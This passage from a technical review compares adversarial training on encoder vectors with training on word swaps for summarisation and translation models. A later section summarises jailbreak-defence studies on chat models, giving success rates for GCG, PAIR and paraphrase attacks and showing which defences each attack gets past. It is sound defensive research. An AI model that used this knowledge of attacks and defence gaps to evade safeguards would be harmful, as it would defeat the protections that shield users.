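Another useful control would be an ordinary model with the same ROUGE score as AdvSumm, perhaps one trained for less time. Comparing the two would show whether AdvSumm reduces bias more than other changes that make summaries worse. Results from plain Flan-T5 already cast some doubt on whether AdvSumm has this advantage for nationalities, though Flan-T5 differs from BART in many other ways.

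Gupta and colleagues also do not report how much results vary between training runs. BART's improvements seem too large to be due to chance, but Flan-T5's change in nationality errors could easily disappear with a different random seed. They did not attack the trained models with word swaps either, so the experiments measure bias but not the robustness that is supposed to reduce it.

They mention gender stereotypes as another target but do not test them. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) provides one possible method. To check whether a summariser invents more men than women, it looks up the invented people in Wikipedia or, failing that, their first names in US census data.

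AdvSumm appeared at a summarisation workshop in November 2025, and there seems to be no published replication or follow-up as of December 2026. Repeating the framing experiment with several random seeds and a noise control would take fairly little compute because Multi-Neus is small.

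## Robustness to vector changes compared with robustness to word changes

People who use a summariser change words, not encoder outputs. They might write "barrister" where the training articles had "attorney", or misspell "conference". Gupta and colleagues trained their models only on perturbed encoder outputs and did not test them on altered articles, so evidence on whether such training helps with changed words has to come from related methods.

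### Scattered points and a solid ball

Let *E(x)* be the encoder output for a source text *x*, and let *S(x)* be the set of texts that differ from *x* only by a harmless edit, such as a synonym or a typo. Someone who wants robustness to words cares about the set

$$\{E(\hat{x}) : \hat{x} \in S(x)\},$$

which is a finite collection of scattered points. AdvSumm trains on points from

$$\{E(x) + \delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

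a continuous region around a single point, usually called a ball. Neither set has to contain the other.

Some edits lie outside the ball at any radius because they change the number of rows in the encoder output, which adding δ cannot do. This happens when the new word has more tokens than the old one, when a word is inserted or deleted, or when the tokeniser splits a typo into extra pieces.

Edits that keep the number of tokens probably miss the ball too. Suppose the entries of *H* have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in BART-base, and the replaced word's new row has a correlation of *r* with its old row. A typical entry then moves by

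$$0.2\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the typical change in an entry is 0.089, about nine times AdvSumm's radius of 0.01. With a correlation of 0.99, it is still 0.028. The correlation must be nearly 0.999 for the typical change to fall to 0.01, and a vector stays inside the ball only if every entry changes by no more than the radius. A radius of 0.1 might cover some synonyms, but it ruined AdvSumm's summaries.

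The ball also contains matrices that no text can produce. There are finitely many texts of a given length but infinitely many points in the ball, so almost every perturbation trains the decoder on a matrix it will never receive in use.

Training on perturbations inside the ball can still make the decoder more robust to those outside it. In the earlier two-entry example, the damage from a step depended on the sum of the decoder's absolute weights, so lowering that sum to resist steps of 0.01 also reduces the damage from steps of 0.1. A real decoder isn't linear, so this protection may fade with distance. Because of the geometry, robustness outside the ball can't be guaranteed, and experiments are needed to measure how much carries over.

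### Nearness and meaning in text autoencoders

A real text whose encoding lies inside the ball may still differ in meaning from the original. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, studied models that compress a sentence into one vector and reconstruct the sentence from it. They made five random strings of 50 zeros and ones, and 100 variants of each by flipping each digit with probability 0.2. Two variants of the same string differ in 16 digits on average, and variants of different strings in about 25. An autoencoder with two-dimensional vectors reconstructed all 500 variants perfectly, but it mixed the five groups in its vector space.

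A theorem in the paper explains why the training objective does not reward placing similar sentences close together. If the encoder can learn any mapping and the training sentences share a fixed set of vectors, every one-to-one assignment of sentences to vectors allows equally good reconstruction. For example, if "The cat sleeps" and "Taxes rose in May" traded vectors, the decoder could learn the new assignment.

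The same thing happened with restaurant reviews. One sentence praised a waitress as attentive and personable, but its five nearest neighbours included "my cashier did not smile, barely said hello". Training the model to restore words randomly deleted from its input made sentences with similar wording about 1.5 to 2 times as likely to be neighbours in the vector space.

This is a reason for caution about BART and T5, but neither model was tested. BART's vector space may be better organised because BART learned by reconstructing corrupted text, which is close to Shen and colleagues' remedy, and because its encoder produces a vector for every token instead of one for the whole sentence.

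Decoding a perturbed vector back into text is one way to check it. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) trained an encoder and decoder to reconstruct news items, applied FGSM with a radius of 0.05 to the vector between the two, and decoded the result. The decoded items were mostly readable, and some of them fooled a news classifier. But the decoder changed the meaning even without an attack, turning a story about American cyclists winning three Olympic medals into one about Indian cricket. This check would be useful for AdvSumm only with a decoder that accurately reproduces unperturbed articles.

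### Word swaps and mixed states in DASum

The SummAttacker team, Chen and colleagues, also built a defence, DASum, which trains BART on altered words and altered vectors together. It adds up four losses:

1. the ordinary cross-entropy on the original article;
2. the cross-entropy on an article altered by SummAttacker;
3. the cross-entropy on the original article with altered decoder states;
4. a consistency loss between the original prediction and each of the other two.

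To alter the decoder states, DASum replaces the embedding of each reference token with an average over the vocabulary,

$$\hat{y}_t = \text{softmax}(l_t / T)\, W,$$

where $l_t$ holds the decoder's scores for all tokens, *W* their embeddings, and *T* is a temperature. Suppose the decoder gives "lawyer" a probability of 0.6, "attorney" 0.3 and "judge" 0.1. At the temperature of 1 used for Gigaword, the average has those weights. At 0.1, the setting for CNN/DailyMail, "lawyer" gets about 99.9% of the weight. The decoder processes both the real and the averaged embeddings, and DASum blends the two sets of states at a randomly chosen layer *k*:

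$$\tilde{h}^k = 0.7\,h^k + 0.3\,\hat{h}^k.$$

Chen and colleagues create these states by interpolation, though they call them adversarial. They do not use a gradient to choose the direction, and the blend does not necessarily raise the loss. The method also does not change the encoder output, so DASum is only indirect evidence about AdvSumm.

The table shows results on Gigaword articles that SummAttacker had altered:

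| Training method | ROUGE-1 | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary fine-tuning | 35.23 | 22.37 |
| DASum | 38.15 | 28.17 |
| DASum without loss on altered articles | 36.71 | 25.76 |
| DASum without loss on mixed states | 37.36 | 25.79 |
| DASum without consistency loss | 37.21 | 25.87 |

Removing the word-level loss lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.44 points, and removing the latent loss lowered it by 0.79. The three removals lowered QuestEval by almost the same amount.

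The test used the same attack as the training, which favours the word-level part. However, the consistency loss also uses the altered articles, so the model may still have learned from them after the team removed the second loss. That would make the word-level part look less important than it is.

DASum made the decoder more stable. The average distance between its final-layer states for original and attacked articles was 1.9, compared with 2.5 for BART. When SummAttacker changed "wildfire" to "bonfire" in the Sun Valley story, DASum still wrote "wildfire". That matches the reference summary, but writing "wildfire" would be an error if the article really were about a bonfire.

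### AdvGrad against AdvSwap

AdvSeq allows a more direct comparison, because Wu and colleagues tested its two halves separately. AdvGrad perturbs word embeddings, AdvSwap replaces words, and both use a consistency loss. These are the scores on unaltered articles:

| Training method | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, QuestEval | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail, QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.88 | 45.89 | 40.79 | 51.15 |
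| AdvGrad | 37.81 | 47.82 | 41.36 | 50.67 |
| AdvSwap | 37.21 | 47.25 | 41.35 | 51.21 |
| Both (AdvSeq) | 37.69 | 47.61 | 41.79 | 51.50 |

On XSum, vector changes alone worked best, and adding word swaps slightly lowered both scores. On CNN/DailyMail, the two methods tied on ROUGE-L, and combining them worked better than either alone. However, FactCC, the other measure of faithfulness, fell on that dataset from 76.09 with ordinary fine-tuning to 72.43 with AdvSeq.

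Wu and colleagues also attacked the trained models with word swaps. They report that AdvSeq's scores fell least on almost every measure, but they discuss only this combined method, not whether AdvGrad alone would have made a model robust to the swaps.

One AdvSeq example shows models guessing a person's origins, which AdvSumm aims to prevent. Given a table of facts about Achille Raffray, a French diplomat who died in Rome, both BART and AdvSeq wrote that he was born in Paris, although the table listed no birthplace. After an attack changed his first name to Jacopo and altered his occupation and some dates, both models wrote that he was born in Rio de Janeiro. AdvSeq had been trained on vector changes and word changes together, but it still invented a birthplace and changed it when the name and other details changed.

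### Clean translation scores

In their own machine translation experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that AdvGen, their word-swap method, improved BLEU by 2.8 points for Chinese-English and 1.6 points for English-German. Its successor, *AdvAug* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), gained up to 4.9 points over a standard Transformer. Chen and colleagues, who developed SummAttacker, note that AdvAug was also effective on noisy text.

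AdvAug generates several altered versions of a sentence and blends their word embeddings. In the earlier toy vocabulary, an equal blend of "kitten" at (1.3, 1.3) and "lion" at (1.1, 1.9) is (1.2, 1.6). The blended sentence is meant to have the same translation as the original. AdvAug covers the space between real edits, while AdvSumm covers a ball around the original, regardless of where the real edits are.

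The random-layer method of Chen and colleagues, the translation team, perturbs hidden vectors along the gradient. They compared it with these earlier methods on unaltered text. The table shows average BLEU over five Chinese-English and two English-French test sets:

| Training method | Chinese to English | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.3 | 39.3 |
| Perturbed word embeddings (Sato and colleagues) | 43.9 | 40.2 |
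| Word swaps (AdvGen) | 45.0 | 40.6 |
| Blended word swaps (AdvAug) | 47.1 | 42.0 |
| Perturbed random layers | 46.7 | 42.3 |
| Perturbed random layers and mixup | 47.5 | 43.1 |

Perturbing random layers scored 1.7 points higher than plain word swaps in both languages and about the same as AdvAug. But implementation seems to matter at least as much as the choice between changing words and changing vectors. Chen and colleagues' own version of embedding-level training scored 46.3 on Chinese-English, 2.4 points higher than the older version in the table.

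Much of the best result also comes from mixup, which needs no adversarial attack. Mixup at hidden layers alone scored 47.4 on Chinese-English, and adding gradient perturbations raised the score by only 0.1. These scores don't show which method is most robust to word changes, because that would require a test on altered sentences.

### Transfer from vectors to words in language models

Stronger evidence that training against vector changes can protect against word changes comes from decoder-only models. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) trained six chat models to refuse harmful requests even when word embeddings were perturbed, and then tested them against six jailbreak attacks that use real text. Four of the attacks append tokens to the request, and two reword it or wrap it in a story. The training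 lowered the attack success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack. For Vicuna-7B, the rate fell from 84.6% to 12.6% for GCG, which appends tokens, and from 64.4% to 7.8% for PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request.

The models became less useful, though. A judge model compared their answers to ordinary questions with those of an older OpenAI model. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 91% to 77%.

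Training on vector changes can make a model more robust to word changes than training on word changes does. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* compared vector training with R2D2, which trains on token sequences found by an attack like GCG. On film-review classifiers based on Llama 3.1 8B, GCG still succeeded 58% of the time after R2D2, compared with 8% after embedding-level training and 2% after hidden-layer training. On the two smaller models, R2D2 tied with embedding-level training. R2D2 also took about 22 times as much computation per step as hidden-layer training. More training might have helped R2D2, since each round covers only a limited number of attacks.

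### Training on both at once

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, found that vector training and word training protect against different attacks. Their word-level training uses paraphrases that try to persuade the model to comply with a harmful request. If *R(x)* is the set of such paraphrases of a request *x*, MixAT draws its training examples from

$$\{x' + \delta : x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\},$$

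where *x′* + δ means the paraphrase's word embeddings plus a perturbation. This puts a ball around each paraphrase instead of only around the original. Half of the training batches use these examples, and the other half perturb the plain request. A simpler variant, DualAT, alternates between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed plain requests.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Zephyr-7B, a chat model. The last column counts requests for which at least one of seven kinds of test succeeded, including asking directly:

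| Training examples | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| GCG token sequences (R2D2) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Either (DualAT) | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Both at once (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

Embedding-level training worked much better against added tokens than against rewording, and the reverse was true of paraphrase training. Combining the two, as MixAT does, protected against both. Results were similar for larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, at least one attack succeeded for 82.5% of requests after embedding-level training, 100% after paraphrase training and 7.5% after MixAT.

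The test set has 40 requests, so one request changes a rate by 2.5 points. DualAT and MixAT differ by three requests on Zephyr, and the paper's text gives MixAT's rate as 12.5% instead of 15%. The gap between mixed and single-method training is much too large for a few requests to matter.

MixAT, which combines embedding-level and paraphrase training, made Zephyr refuse fewer harmless requests than embedding-level training alone. Zephyr complied with 98.8% of harmless requests before training, 94% after paraphrase training, 74% after MixAT and 50% after embedding-level training. A MixAT step took about 50% longer than an embedding-level step, but MixAT needed fewer steps and cost about $11 in total, compared with $20 for embedding-level training. When the team generated all the examples in advance on the original model, instead of generating fresh ones during training, the share of requests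 with at least one successful attack roughly doubled.

### What a larger radius can prove

Fu and Wang also offer a theoretical reason why vector training protects against changed inputs. They study a simplified transformer that sees *N* example pairs and predicts the answer for a new input. An attacker may move *M* of the example inputs by a distance of up to ρ, while training perturbs the embeddings by up to ε. The expected error under attack is at most

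$$O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1),$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions. For a given embedding matrix, a larger training radius lowers the first term.

The theorem deals with continuous inputs, where moving an input by ρ moves its embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$, so a large enough ball around the embedding covers every allowed change. It doesn't address the hardest part of the word problem, which is that no similar limit applies to how far a synonym moves an encoder output.

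A smaller error bound doesn't always mean a better model. With a fixed embedding matrix, the trained model's prediction shrinks to zero as ε grows. A model that always answers zero is perfectly robust but useless, and the bound's *O*(1) term hides its constant error. AdvSumm's summaries at a radius of 0.1 may show this problem in practice.

### Applying this to a summariser

The success of adversarial training on vectors in chat models doesn't show that perturbing *H* would make summaries robust to changed words. A chat model should refuse a harmful request however it is worded, so the correct output is nearly the same across the whole perturbation ball, and the main danger is refusing too much. A summariser, by contrast, has to ignore a change from "attorney" to "barrister" but respond to a change from 12 deaths to 19.

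MixAT's design would be easy to adapt. A training step could swap some words in the article, encode the altered version and then perturb the encoder's output, giving *E(x̂)* + δ. The swaps could change the number of tokens because they happen before encoding. Each step would need one extra full pass to choose the swaps and one extra decoder pass to find δ. By the earlier count for a 1,000-token article and a 25-token summary, this would take about 2.15 times the computation of ordinary training, compared with 1.15 times for AdvSumm.

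For a developer worried about typos and rewording, the evidence favours training on word changes, with perturbations of *H* as an addition that takes little extra compute.

| | Perturbing the encoder output | Changing words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gives the exact slope at *H*, and steps can be any size | Helps rank real words, but is unreliable for distant ones |
| Added cost per step | One decoder pass, or about 15% for a long article and short summary | At most 20% of training time for AdvGen, but far more for R2D2's token search |
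| Readable examples | No, unless a separate decoder can reconstruct the text accurately | Yes, though some are ungrammatical |
| Control of meaning | Only the radius, which measures distance | Candidate lists, similarity limits and human checks, all imperfect |
| Attacks covered | Small changes to *H* in any direction; no test on changed words | Mainly the kinds of change used in training |
| Evidence | AdvSumm's bias tests; indirect support from embedding and hidden-layer training in decoder-only models | DASum on attacked articles, as part of a combined method; AdvSwap and AdvGen on clean text; AdvAug on clean and noisy text; paraphrase training in chat models |
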